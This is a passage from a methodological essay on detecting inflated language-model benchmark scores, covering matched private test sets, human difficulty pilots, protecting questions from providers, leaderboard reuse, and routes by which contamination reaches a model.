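A cheaper version uses one pilot and randomly splits the participants into two halves. The team uses the first half's answers to select questions and the second half's to measure how closely their difficulty matches. Engstrom and colleagues did something similar with the original ImageNet data. They matched pictures using five workers' judgments and found that those judgments overestimated the true frequencies, as measured by the remaining workers, by 2 to 3 points. With 30 answers per question, the team would use 15 to select and 15 to measure. Selection would be less precise with half the answers, but the team would know how far off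 the match was.

Suppose the second pilot shows that the private set is 3 points harder for people. Swapping hard questions for easier ones until the two sets' scores match would repeat the original mistake with new data. The team should either keep the set and adjust for the 3 points in the analysis, or choose questions again using both pilots and run a third to measure the new set's difficulty.

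ARC-AGI-2 was a careful project, but it stopped after the first step. The public test in the previous version had turned out easier than the private one, so Chollet and colleagues set out to make the new sets equally hard. They tested 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at parts of the puzzles. They used the results to assemble public, semi-private and private evaluation sets on which average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 point.

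But only two to ten people had tried each puzzle, and the researchers don't report measuring afterward how well the finished sets matched. Newly written puzzles went mainly into the private sets, while those already published stayed in the public one, so the sets drew on different pools. By the simplified formula, matching with five people per puzzle would leave 44% of any difference in difficulty between the pools. If the new puzzles were 5 points harder for people, the sets would still differ by about 2 points. That gap may not matter for a benchmark on which the best models initially scored 3%, but it would matter in a test for 5 points of inflation.

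*ARC-AGI-3* describes testing games on people for a different purpose, to check that people could solve them. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two completed it. In total, 486 people played for 427.9 hours, almost exactly the time needed for the 300-question pilot. The rule shows that people can solve the games but hardly measures difficulty, since a game that only one person in ten can solve would pass about a quarter of the time. The foundation also deliberately made the 25 public games easier than the 110 private ones and covered different mechanics in each set. A model may therefore do better on the public games simply because they are easier.

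### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) mixed 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures and had five trained people label them all, counting any valid label as correct. The people's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1 point, but the models lost 5 to 8 points on the new pictures.

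The human result is imprecise. Each person's difference has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and most of them scored around 95%, where differences in difficulty hardly show. That may be why they found the sets equally difficult when the untrained workers did not. All five practised only on old pictures, and three had reviewed both sets many months earlier. Still, a true difference of 2 points for people would leave most of the models' drop unexplained.

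Recht and colleagues found evidence that the drop did not come from years of tuning models to the old test set. The ranking of the models barely changed on the new pictures, and the models with the best old scores lost the least accuracy. So two test sets that people find about equally hard can still show an accuracy gap as large as any on GSM1k, with little sign of overfitting to the old set.

Li, Chen and colleagues also found only weak agreement between how hard exam questions are for people and how hard they are for language models. They measured difficulty for more than 20 models from the questions each model got wrong, then compared it with results from real candidates in medicine, English reading and the SAT, a US college admissions test. The models' own guesses about difficulty had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the human results, and the difficulty measured from their errors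 agreed with those results even less. Many questions that people found difficult were trivial for the models. Part of the weak agreement may come from using strong models on exams that are too easy for them, because a question that nearly every model answers correctly leaves little variation to correlate with the human results.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that human-based measures of difficulty mostly correlate weakly with difficulty for models, and that for MMLU-Pro the correlations are absent or negative. Agreement is closer in mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) finds a correlation of −0.52 between the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 problems and the problems' ratings on a difficulty scale made for human competitors, so the models tended to fail more often on problems rated harder.

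Smaller studies add little. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) found a significant correlation with people's results on 18 analogy problems only for GPT-4o-mini with one of the prompts (0.53). With 18 problems, any correlation below about 0.47 would not have been statistically significant.

*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, shows that difficulty for people only partly predicts difficulty for models. Three people attempted each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three people missed and 46.8% of those that all three solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed. The researchers examined those puzzles and found no single reason for this.

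A comparison of whole sets can still be valid when people and models disagree about which individual questions are hard. If questions that are unusually hard for models are equally common in both sets, their effect averages out and the ordinary standard error covers it. The comparison can be biased if a feature that makes questions harder only for models is more common in one set. Large numbers in arithmetic problems are an example, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers. A pilot on people would probably miss such a feature, so the study still needs careful specifications and, if suitable ones exist, reference models.

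It also follows that a difference in human solve rates can't be subtracted from a model's gap point for point. In ImageNet, a difference of 4.5 points in average selection frequency went with 8.1 points of the models' drop. For Aya on the Dutch puzzles, the relationship was much flatter: going from none to all of the people succeeding raised its accuracy by only 29 points. (Three judgments are a noisy measure, so the true relationship is probably steeper.)

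The team can use the private questions, which the models can't have memorised, to estimate how much each model's accuracy changes with the human solve rate. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by 0.5 points for each one-point rise in the solve rate. The model should then score about 1.5 points lower on a private set that is 3 points harder for people. Chance error in the solve rates flattens this relationship too. If true solve rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and each estimate has a standard error of 8.4, the measured slope will be about 15% too low, and the corrected drop is nearer 1.8 points.

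## Running the models without leaking the questions

Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers gives the developer a copy of the private questions. Human exams carry less of this risk. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that candidates have limited memories and rarely spread what they remember, whereas a provider can log the full text of every question.

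*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of AI papers which found that 42% may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used services whose terms did not rule out training on it. The survey counted 4.7 million exposed examples from 263 benchmarks, but it doesn't show how many of them OpenAI trained on.

Exposing the questions during a run doesn't affect that run's results, because answering questions doesn't change a model's weights. It can distort later results if the provider trains a new version on the stored text and someone tests that version on the same questions. A study that tests every model once, within a few days, therefore needs much less protection than a benchmark meant to last for years. The team should debug its software on public questions and send the private ones only once it works. If it wants several answers to each question,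 it should collect them all in the same run.

### Keeping the questions away from the provider

If a model's weights are downloadable, the safest option is for the team to copy them to its own computer, disconnect the computer from the internet and only then load the questions. Paying another company to host the model is more convenient, but it unnecessarily exposes the questions to that company.

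For other models, secure hardware could give similar protection. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the testers encrypt the questions, and the hardware decrypts both only inside the sealed part. Rajore and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each question took 0.0535 seconds, compared with 0.0530 on the same hardware without the protection.

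They also tried secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which two computers work out the answer together without either seeing the other's data. Predicting one word with a small model took 12.3 seconds per question, and the computers exchanged about 39 gigabytes of data per question, or about 199,000 gigabytes for 5,153 questions. The method is impractical for a reasoning model that writes thousands of words before it answers.

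Secure hardware is cheap enough, but the developer has to agree to load its weights onto that hardware. A company may not want to do that for a study of whether its scores are inflated. For most leading models, the team will have to rely on the provider's terms.

### What the providers' terms allow

A provider that promises not to train on customers' data may still store it. Under zero data retention, the provider deletes the questions and responses once it has processed them. A court once ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company had never had their data.

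The table lists the main terms for storing prompts and responses. They come from OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the abuse-monitoring terms for Google Cloud. The Gemini API policy dates from February 2026 and the others from November.

| Service | Default storage | Way to avoid storage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval |
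| Claude Fable 5.2 | At least 30 days | Temporary option for eligible customers |
| Gemini API | 55 days | None mentioned |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Exemption for customers with a master agreement |
| Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | For some models, with the developer's approval |

OpenAI and Google say they do not train on this data, although OpenAI's customers can opt in. Anthropic says it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will" (quoted in Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). But Google's commitment not to use prompts to improve its products covers only paid services (*Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*), so a team that runs its questions on a free quota can't rely on it.

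Even with zero retention, a tester can leak questions by using the wrong feature. OpenAI's exemption does not cover its batch service, file storage or evaluation tool, which keep data until the customer deletes it. Someone with 600 questions to run would be likely to use these features, but sending each question as a separate ordinary request is safer.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation declined at the time to run its verified tests on the model because they would have exposed its private puzzles. Anthropic later offered eligible customers zero retention until it has a new system ready that keeps the monitoring data on servers the customer controls. The offer covers customers' "own internal business applications", and it isn't clear whether an outside test of the model would qualify. A team should ask for written confirmation that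 its test is covered and save a copy of the terms in force on the day of the test.

Outsiders can't check whether a provider keeps these promises. As of September 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its new monitoring system. So although ARC Prize's contracts require zero retention from every provider it tests, it still calls the puzzles it sends them "semi-private", because some may leak over time. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 of these puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC Prize decides its prize competition with a separate private set that only a few trusted parties can access.

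### The same conditions for both sets

The team has to measure the public score itself, because a developer's published figure may come from a different set-up. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the model with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and reported a higher score than Claude Opus 5's. If a study took its public score from one of these set-ups and its private score from the other, most of the gap between the scores could come from the software.

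The reasoning budget alone can have a large effect on a model's score. Patel and colleagues found a difference of 0.6 to 0.9 logits between the lowest and highest reasoning settings for several model families on GIM. A drop of 0.9 logits would take a model from 80% accuracy to 62%. A study that compared a developer's score at the highest setting with a new run at the lowest could show an 18-point gap for this reason.

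Both sets need the same instructions, worked examples, temperature and limit on response length. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the team should leave those at the default for both sets. The simplest way to equalise everything else is to shuffle the public and private questions into one queue and ask each one in a new conversation. Then, if the provider changes the model during the run, the change affects both sets about equally.

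Web search must be off. ARC Prize never enables it, because a search could leak its semi-private puzzles to the web. A model with search could also look up the answers to the public questions during the run. If the public benchmark normally allows a calculator or a programming tool, the model should have the same tool for both sets, and the tool should run on the team's own computer without internet access.

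Marking can leak more than the test itself, because an online model that judges the responses receives the correct answers as well as the questions. A short program can mark multiple-choice and numerical answers, and the team can run a downloaded model to judge open answers. Patel and colleagues found that their five judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 points, so the same judge has to mark both the public and the private questions. One of the five, Gemma 4 31B, can be downloaded.

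#### Failed and incomplete responses

A failed connection doesn't reflect the model's ability, and the team should retry it the same number of times for both sets. Deciding what to do is harder when a model runs out of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page on the current version of the research-level mathematics benchmark, gives a limit of a million tokens per problem. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message, and it gets no points if it submits nothing.

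Patel and colleagues instead treat truncated and empty responses as missing, because many result from technical faults. That suits their statistical model, which accounts for the difficulty of the missing questions, but it can inflate a model's score when accuracies are compared directly. If a model answers 150 of 200 private questions correctly and runs out of tokens on ten others, its accuracy is 75.0% with those ten counted as wrong and 78.9% with them left out. If the model runs out of tokens less often on the public questions, leaving out these responses hides part of the gap between the two sets. It is better to count answers that exceed the token limit as wrong in both sets and to report how often this happened in each.

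The team also has to check which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks, about 35% of which Fable 5 refused and passed to Claude Opus 4.8. The system recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the response, so someone who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

### How a private set wears out

A private set can lose its value even if nobody leaks a question, because each published score gives developers some information about it. Truong and colleagues mention reports that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous responses, and published only the strongest. Suppose a developer did the same with 200 private questions, and all 27 versions had a true accuracy of 80%. If the correlation between the versions' results were 0.5, the best would score about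 84% by luck, which would hide 4 points of inflation in the public score.

Two papers from 2015 analyse this problem for holdout data, the data that researchers set aside for a final test. In one of them, *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated data with random labels, so that no method could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who repeatedly consulted the holdout data when choosing which variables to use could still reach an apparent accuracy above 60% on it. Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst sees. If the results on the training data and the holdout data are close, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise the analyst sees the holdout result with random noise added. In a test for inflation, the public set would serve as the training data, and developers would learn about the private score only when it differed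 clearly from the public one.

Blum and Hardt studied leaderboards in *The Ladder*. They describe an attack in which a competitor submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above average and combines them by majority vote. With 200 true-or-false questions and 100 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 66%, although the competitor had not read a single question. The Ladder algorithm defends against this by announcing a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Apart from a constant factor, the leaderboard's error then stays below

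(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of questions and k the number of submissions. The error grows very slowly with k, so the method works well for large test sets. But with 200 questions and 100 submissions the expression comes to 0.37, or 37 points, so the guarantee is useless for a private set of that size.

Neither algorithm helps if a provider has kept the text of the questions. For a small set, limiting what developers can learn is more practical. The team can test each model once, publish only overall scores, and refuse to retest improved versions. ARC Prize similarly tells developers that its tests are "not a development tool". According to Truong and colleagues, Scale AI blocks models from its private leaderboards if an earlier test may have exposed them to the prompts.

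Developers can also train a model for a kind of question without seeing the private ones. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Claude Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public by then. On Witness, another private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Kimi K3 and Fable 5, within the margin of error. Such training would make an ARC-AGI-3 score a weaker sign of general reasoning. It matters less in a comparison of matched sets, because a skill that works equally well on new questions of the same kind does not inflate the public score relative to the private one.

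ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles, because a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. However, the gap also shrinks when models approach 100% on both sets. For some outside submissions, ARC Prize accepts a new score on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. With 120 semi-private puzzles and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the semi-private score alone is 4.6 points, so about half of systems with no true gap would fail this check by chance.

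### Reserve questions and release dates

A more direct check for leaks is a reserve of unused questions, like the one Zhang and colleagues kept for GSM1k. Suppose a team has 600 finished questions. It can withhold a random 200 from all online models and use only the other 400 in the first study. A year later, it runs a new model on all 600 and compares its accuracy on the two groups. At 80% accuracy, the minimum detectable effect is 9.7 points. This run exposes the 200 reserved questions too, so the next study needs new ones.

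Holding back a third of the questions also makes the first study less precise. A team that plans only one comparison should use all of its questions.

The team should eventually publish the questions so that others can check them. It should announce the date in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k, because otherwise it is easy to keep postponing the release, especially if the results are embarrassing. For a single study, a year after the results is reasonable. The team should release the models' responses at the same time, so that readers can mark them again and look for errors in the answer key.

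### Why outsiders should trust a private test

Until the release date, readers have to trust that the questions are good. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answer key and scoring rules. They would publish its design, which consists of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this on the SAT, which keeps its current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

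Truong and colleagues also discuss supporters of full openness, who argue that hiding anything invites bias and favours people with special access, and that the answer to contamination is to keep adding new questions. Supporters of full secrecy argue that models can memorise almost anything, so publishing any details invites gaming. Truong and colleagues' compromise suits a test for inflation well, except that they would also hide the scoring rules, because developers can tune a model to a known formula. Here, the marking program has to be public so that others can reproduce the score on the public set, and a developer gains little from knowing how a program reads a letter from A to D.

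Such a study should publish the instructions to the question writers, the rules for rejecting drafts, the pilot results for each set, a few sample questions and the exact prompts. It should also name everyone who paid for the questions or had access to them.

#### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath shows why access to a benchmark's questions and solutions matters. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the benchmark, announced it in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI did not make clear that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see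 most of the solutions.

Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on this material, according to a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote in a public post quoted by The Decoder that he believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test on a holdout set. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from access without training, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

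The holdout set was a sensible response, but weaker than it sounds. The reply describes the set as "unseen" by OpenAI, but Epoch AI's fuller explanation says the company would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. It could then pay mathematicians to solve them. Fifty problems are also too few to detect moderate inflation. If a model's true accuracy is 30%, comparing its results on those 50 with its results on the other 250 can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

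Secrecy also made errors in FrontierMath harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The difficulty of the problems must explain many of these errors, but hardly anyone outside the project had been able to check the problems for a year and a half. Epoch AI has published 12 of the current 338 problems and says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

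A team testing for inflation can avoid the same dispute if the companies whose models it tests neither fund the questions nor see them early. ARC Prize does accept donations from AI companies, but it discloses them and gives donors no access to its private puzzles.

#### What an auditor could check

An outside auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can examine the private questions, which readers can't see. The auditor should first recompute the hashes to confirm that the questions are the ones the team registered before the test. The auditor can then choose a random sample of questions for independent experts, who solve them and look for earlier versions.

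The auditor can also rerun a downloaded model on an isolated computer and check whether it gets a similar score on both sets. This would reveal most mistakes in the marking program. The auditor can use providers' billing records to see how many requests the team made. If the team reports one run of each model but paid for five, it may have published only the result it liked best.

ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its policy and methods, but not each result. In a study that publishes a single comparison, an auditor could reasonably check the result as well, since there would be only one set of runs to check. But the auditor could not confirm that the providers deleted the questions, because that would require inspecting the providers' own systems.

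## What a gap, or no gap, shows

Suppose the target model got 528 of 600 public questions right (88%) and 474 of 600 private ones (79%). A reference model, trained before the public benchmark appeared, scored 70% on the public questions and 66% on the private ones. These figures are invented, but a real study would analyse its results in the same way.

### From four scores to one sentence

The target model's raw gap is 9 points, with a standard error of 2.1. If the two sets were equally hard and the public score were not inflated, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But the reference model also scored lower on the private set, by 4 points, which suggests that the private set is harder. Subtracting those 4 points leaves an adjusted gap of 5. The confidence interval for the adjusted gap depends on how often the two models miss the same questions, which the team can count.

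| Calculation | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target's raw gap | 9.0 | 4.8 to 13.2 |
| Reference model's raw gap | 4.0 | −1.3 to 9.3 |
| Adjusted gap, correlation 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.2 to 9.8 |
| Adjusted gap, correlation 0.3 | 5.0 | −0.7 to 10.7 |
| Adjusted gap calculated in logits, correlation 0.3 | 6.1 | 1.7 to 10.6 |

A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic for two models with such different accuracies, because the reference model would have to miss about 66 of the 72 public questions that the target missed. At a correlation of 0.3 it would miss about 48 of them, and the interval would include zero. If the team calculates in logits, which makes more sense for accuracies this different, the interval excludes zero again. The same answers can therefore lead to either conclusion, so the team has to choose the formula before it sees any scores.

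Splitting the questions into four domains of 150 leaves too few in each to draw a firm conclusion about any one domain. A domain with the same percentages has a raw gap of 9 points with an interval of 0.7 to 17.3, which barely excludes zero and includes it after a correction for testing four domains. The interval for the adjusted gap runs from −4.7 to 14.7 even at the favourable correlation. If the true raw gap were 9 points in every domain, the largest and smallest of the four observed gaps would still typically differ by about 9 points by chance, so a gap of 13 points in law and 4 in physics would be unremarkable.

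If the plan specified simple subtraction and the correlation was 0.5, a careful report could read: "The model scored 9 points lower on new private questions than on public ones (95% interval 4.8 to 13.2). After correction for difficulty with one reference model, the estimated inflation is 5 points (0.2 to 9.8). This test does not identify the cause of the inflation." The second interval assumes that the reference model's score is not inflated and that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. Even if both assumptions hold and the true inflation is 5 points, a repeat of the study would find a significant adjusted gap only about half the time.

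*CoEval* (2026) reports a small adjusted gap from real models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to memorise 200 public science questions from the SciQ benchmark. It scored 100% on those and 74% on 100 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, the reference model, scored 62.5% and 53%. The researchers attribute the difference between the two gaps, about 16 points, to "pure memorization". However, they also describe SciQ as old and popular enough to be in current models' training data. If this inflated GPT-4o-mini's score on the public questions, 16 points is too low. The sample is also small, and if the two models' results are uncorrelated, the interval runs from about 2 to 31 points.

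### Other explanations of a gap

If the private questions are harder, models that cannot have seen the public ones should lose accuracy too. That happened with the new version of ImageNet, where every model lost accuracy but the ranking barely changed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that newer models had had more time to adapt to the old test set. If adaptation had caused the drop, those models should have fallen in the ranking. A drop shared by all models therefore suggests a difference between the question sets, while a drop confined to one developer's models suggests that their public scores are inflated. This reasoning is weaker for a benchmark like MMLU, which nearly every current model may have seen.

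Errors in the private answer key also lower every model's score. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 questions, and a review judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Removing the doubtful questions did not change the models' ranking, but such questions can create a gap if one set has more of them than the other. After the run, the team can list the questions that every model missed in each set and have experts solve them again without seeing the key. The team should apply any corrections to both sets and report the corrected result separately from the planned one.

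Leaks and faulty marking can also occur together. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives both flawed tests and leaked tasks as reasons for abandoning a benchmark the company had helped create. Flawed tests lower a public score and leaks raise it, so two large errors can offset each other and leave a small gap.

Whether memory helps can depend on the form of the question. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months. (This is not the Zhang of the GSM1k study.) On average, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after their training cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers. When the questions were sentences from abstracts with words blanked out, accuracy tended to fall after the cutoff. It fell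 by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one collection of papers, but by only 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on the main collection, which could be chance. A visible drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, also disappeared when a model reworded the problems.

If the team suspects that the two sets differ in form, it can convert both to another format, for example by removing the answer options, and see whether the gap remains.

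Practice with one question format can raise scores a great deal. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models. Those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, both leads shrank to half a point. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions as MMLU-style multiple choice. Memorised test questions would not explain why the lead depended on the format.

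Such practice also raises scores on a well-matched private set, so it produces a gap only to the extent that the training resembled the public questions more than the private ones. If the models are downloadable, the team can give the target and the reference model the same extra practice in the private set's format and test them again. A gap caused by an unfamiliar format should shrink, while one caused by memorised answers should mostly remain.

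A developer can also inflate a score without improper training, by releasing whichever version of a model did best on the benchmark. Suppose it has 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 88% and a correlation of 0.5 between their results. Choosing the top scorer raises the score by luck, adding about 3 points on a benchmark with 198 questions, 1.2 points on GSM8K's 1,319 and 0.4 on MMLU's 14,042. If the 600 public questions in the worked example were the whole benchmark, this could account for about 1.8 points of the 5-point gap.

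Repeated choices during training can have larger effects, because they change what the model learns. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of training data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. If a developer has published intermediate versions of a model, the team can test several of them. A version chosen for a lucky score should score higher than the versions just before and after it on the public questions, but not on the private ones.

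### Why a gap does not prove that questions leaked

The comparison measures how much of a score fails to carry over to new questions, and several causes can have the same effect. In the worked example, if the reference model's 4-point drop came entirely from the new questions being harder, the model's true accuracy on the public questions would be 83%. Memorising the answers to about 29% of the public questions would then inflate its score by 5 points. A lucky choice of version, combined with practice on questions slightly more like the public set than the new one, might inflate it by the same amount.

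Researchers disagree about whether the definition of contamination should depend on what caused an inflated score. Dekoninck and colleagues, who define contamination by its effect on the score, give three reasons. First, users need to know whether the score predicts performance elsewhere. Second, training data collected from the whole internet contains something similar to almost any task, so it is hard to say where contamination begins. Third, a definition based on leaked questions leaves out inflation that comes from choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. These are good reasons to measure inflation, but a developer who wants to remove it still needs to know the cause, because filtering the training data will not correct a score that came from choosing the version that happened to score highest. A report that found only a gap should therefore call the score "inflated",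 which means the same thing to readers under either definition.

Proof of a leak has to come from the content of a model's responses or from its training data. The ERNIE base model's recitation of test questions is one example, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a less certain case. One Terminal-Bench task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks also give standard ranges, so this match alone could be general knowledge. A comparison with the previous model, Kimi-K3, is more convincing. When both were asked in the same way about 66 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules for 34 and Kimi-K3 for six, according to an automatic judge.

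### Why an inflated score may show no gap

Suppose instead that the target scored 88% on the public set and 87% on the private one. The raw gap is 1 point, with an interval of −2.7 to 4.7. If the sets are equally hard, this makes inflation of more than about 5 points unlikely. It does not show that there is none, and even the limit of 5 points can be wrong:

- The private questions may be easier. If the reference model rose from 70% to 74%, the private set would be about 4 points easier, and the target's adjusted gap would be 5 points instead of 1. A reference model whose own public score is inflated would hide this.
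- The private questions may have leaked too. A model with a true accuracy of 75% that recalls a fifth of the public answers and a tenth of the private ones will score 80% and 77.5%. The gap is half the inflation.
- The study may be too small. In the worked example, the minimum detectable adjusted gap is about 7 points even at a correlation of 0.5.
- The model may be so accurate that a study of this size would miss any inflation there is room for.

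A strong model can also have seen most of a benchmark in training and gained almost nothing, because it would have solved those questions anyway. The lack of a gap then correctly shows that its score is little inflated, but doesn't show that its training data were free of benchmark questions. In the GSM1k study, Zhang and colleagues found a similar case among weaker models, the Llemma family.

*Test of Time* offers a possible explanation for why exposure sometimes does not help. The researchers took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. For each paper, they wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and had a language model generate another question. They then estimated which documents in a sample of 10,000 from the training data had most influenced each of OLMo 2's answers. The source paper ranked as most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but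 only 17.5% of the generated ones. OLMo 2 apparently drew on the papers much less when the question did not repeat their wording. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 40 papers and one model.

### Five routes to a contaminated score

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination by the safeguards that fail to stop it. They count a score as contaminated if information about the answers reached the model other than through the ability the score is supposed to measure. They distinguish five such routes and claim that keeping the test set private closes only the direct one. The table's first three columns follow their scheme, and the last column applies it to private questions that are also new and matched in difficulty to the public ones.

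| Route | What reaches the model | Main safeguard | Do new, matched private questions close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, even if reworded | Keeping the questions out of training data | Mostly |
| Derivative | The document that the question came from | Questions that no single source answers | Only if the writers avoid published problems |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Outcomes still unknown at the training cutoff | Only if the outcome is also new |
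| Distributional | The pattern that the questions follow | Altered or newly generated versions of the questions | No |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolating the test and checking what the model did | Only under suitable test conditions |

Secrecy may not completely prevent even direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues' rule for distinguishing it from derivative contamination is to ask whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's training text that does the same thing. This is a standard exercise, so the function would probably have been there even if MBPP had never existed. The text poses the test question in another form, so it looks like direct contamination by the definition in the table, but not by the rule, because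 secrecy would not have helped. A new private question can have the same problem if the search for earlier versions misses one.

#### Derivative and temporal contamination

Contamination through source material matters most for questions based on published cases. If a private medical question comes from a case report, a model trained on that report can recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. Writing the question after the model's training cutoff does not help if the report was published before the cutoff. Writers can avoid this problem by inventing the case and using published sources only for general medical knowledge.

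Old sources distort the gap between two sets' scores mainly when they affect one set more than the other. If both sets come from well-known case reports, the model's recall of those reports raises both scores, and the gap doesn't show it. If the public questions come from old reports and the private ones from reports published after the model's training cutoff, the gap will include the advantage of having read the old reports.

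Temporal contamination arises when a model already knows the result it is supposed to forecast. For example, a model may already know who won a 2025 election even if the question about it was written in December 2026. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasting, every model with enough data was more accurate on events settled before its training cutoff, by up to 26 points. On later events, the lead of cloud-based models over locally run ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9%. Some of this could reflect differences in how predictable the events were. New questions about events after the cutoff rule out this contamination. It hardly arises for MMLU, which has no forecasting questions.

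#### The pattern of the questions

New, matched questions do not address the distributional route, and close matching makes it harder to detect. If a model has learned a trick for one style of puzzle, the trick will also work on private puzzles in that style. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the MBPP tasks, it scored 14 points higher on that half than on the other. With reworded versions, the difference was only 1.5 points, although accuracy on the unseen half had risen by 7. A matched private set would probably have revealed the training on exact copies but not the training on reworded ones. Each half had only about 210 tasks, so both differences are rough estimates.

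Whether the second result counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure. The gain carried over to new MBPP tasks, and accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%, so some of the gain may have been real programming skill. On MuSR, by contrast, the gain did not carry over to the related benchmark, though that control was weak. Dekoninck and colleagues make the distinction explicit by comparing a score with results on reworded questions, on new questions of the same kind, or on another benchmark for the same ability. A private set provides the second comparison, so it can show that a GSM8K score holds for new problems like those in GSM8K, but not that it holds for arithmetic in general.

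To test whether a model has learned a pattern, Angulo and colleagues propose choosing in advance changes that leave the tested ability the same, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant sentence, and reporting the scores before and after. An irrelevant sentence can also make a problem harder for people, so the altered questions need a pilot too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If one model's lead over another is large on the target benchmark and absent on the control, the lead may not reflect a general ability. Neither method gives a precise estimate of score inflation, since both change more than the model's familiarity with the questions.

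#### Answers found during the test

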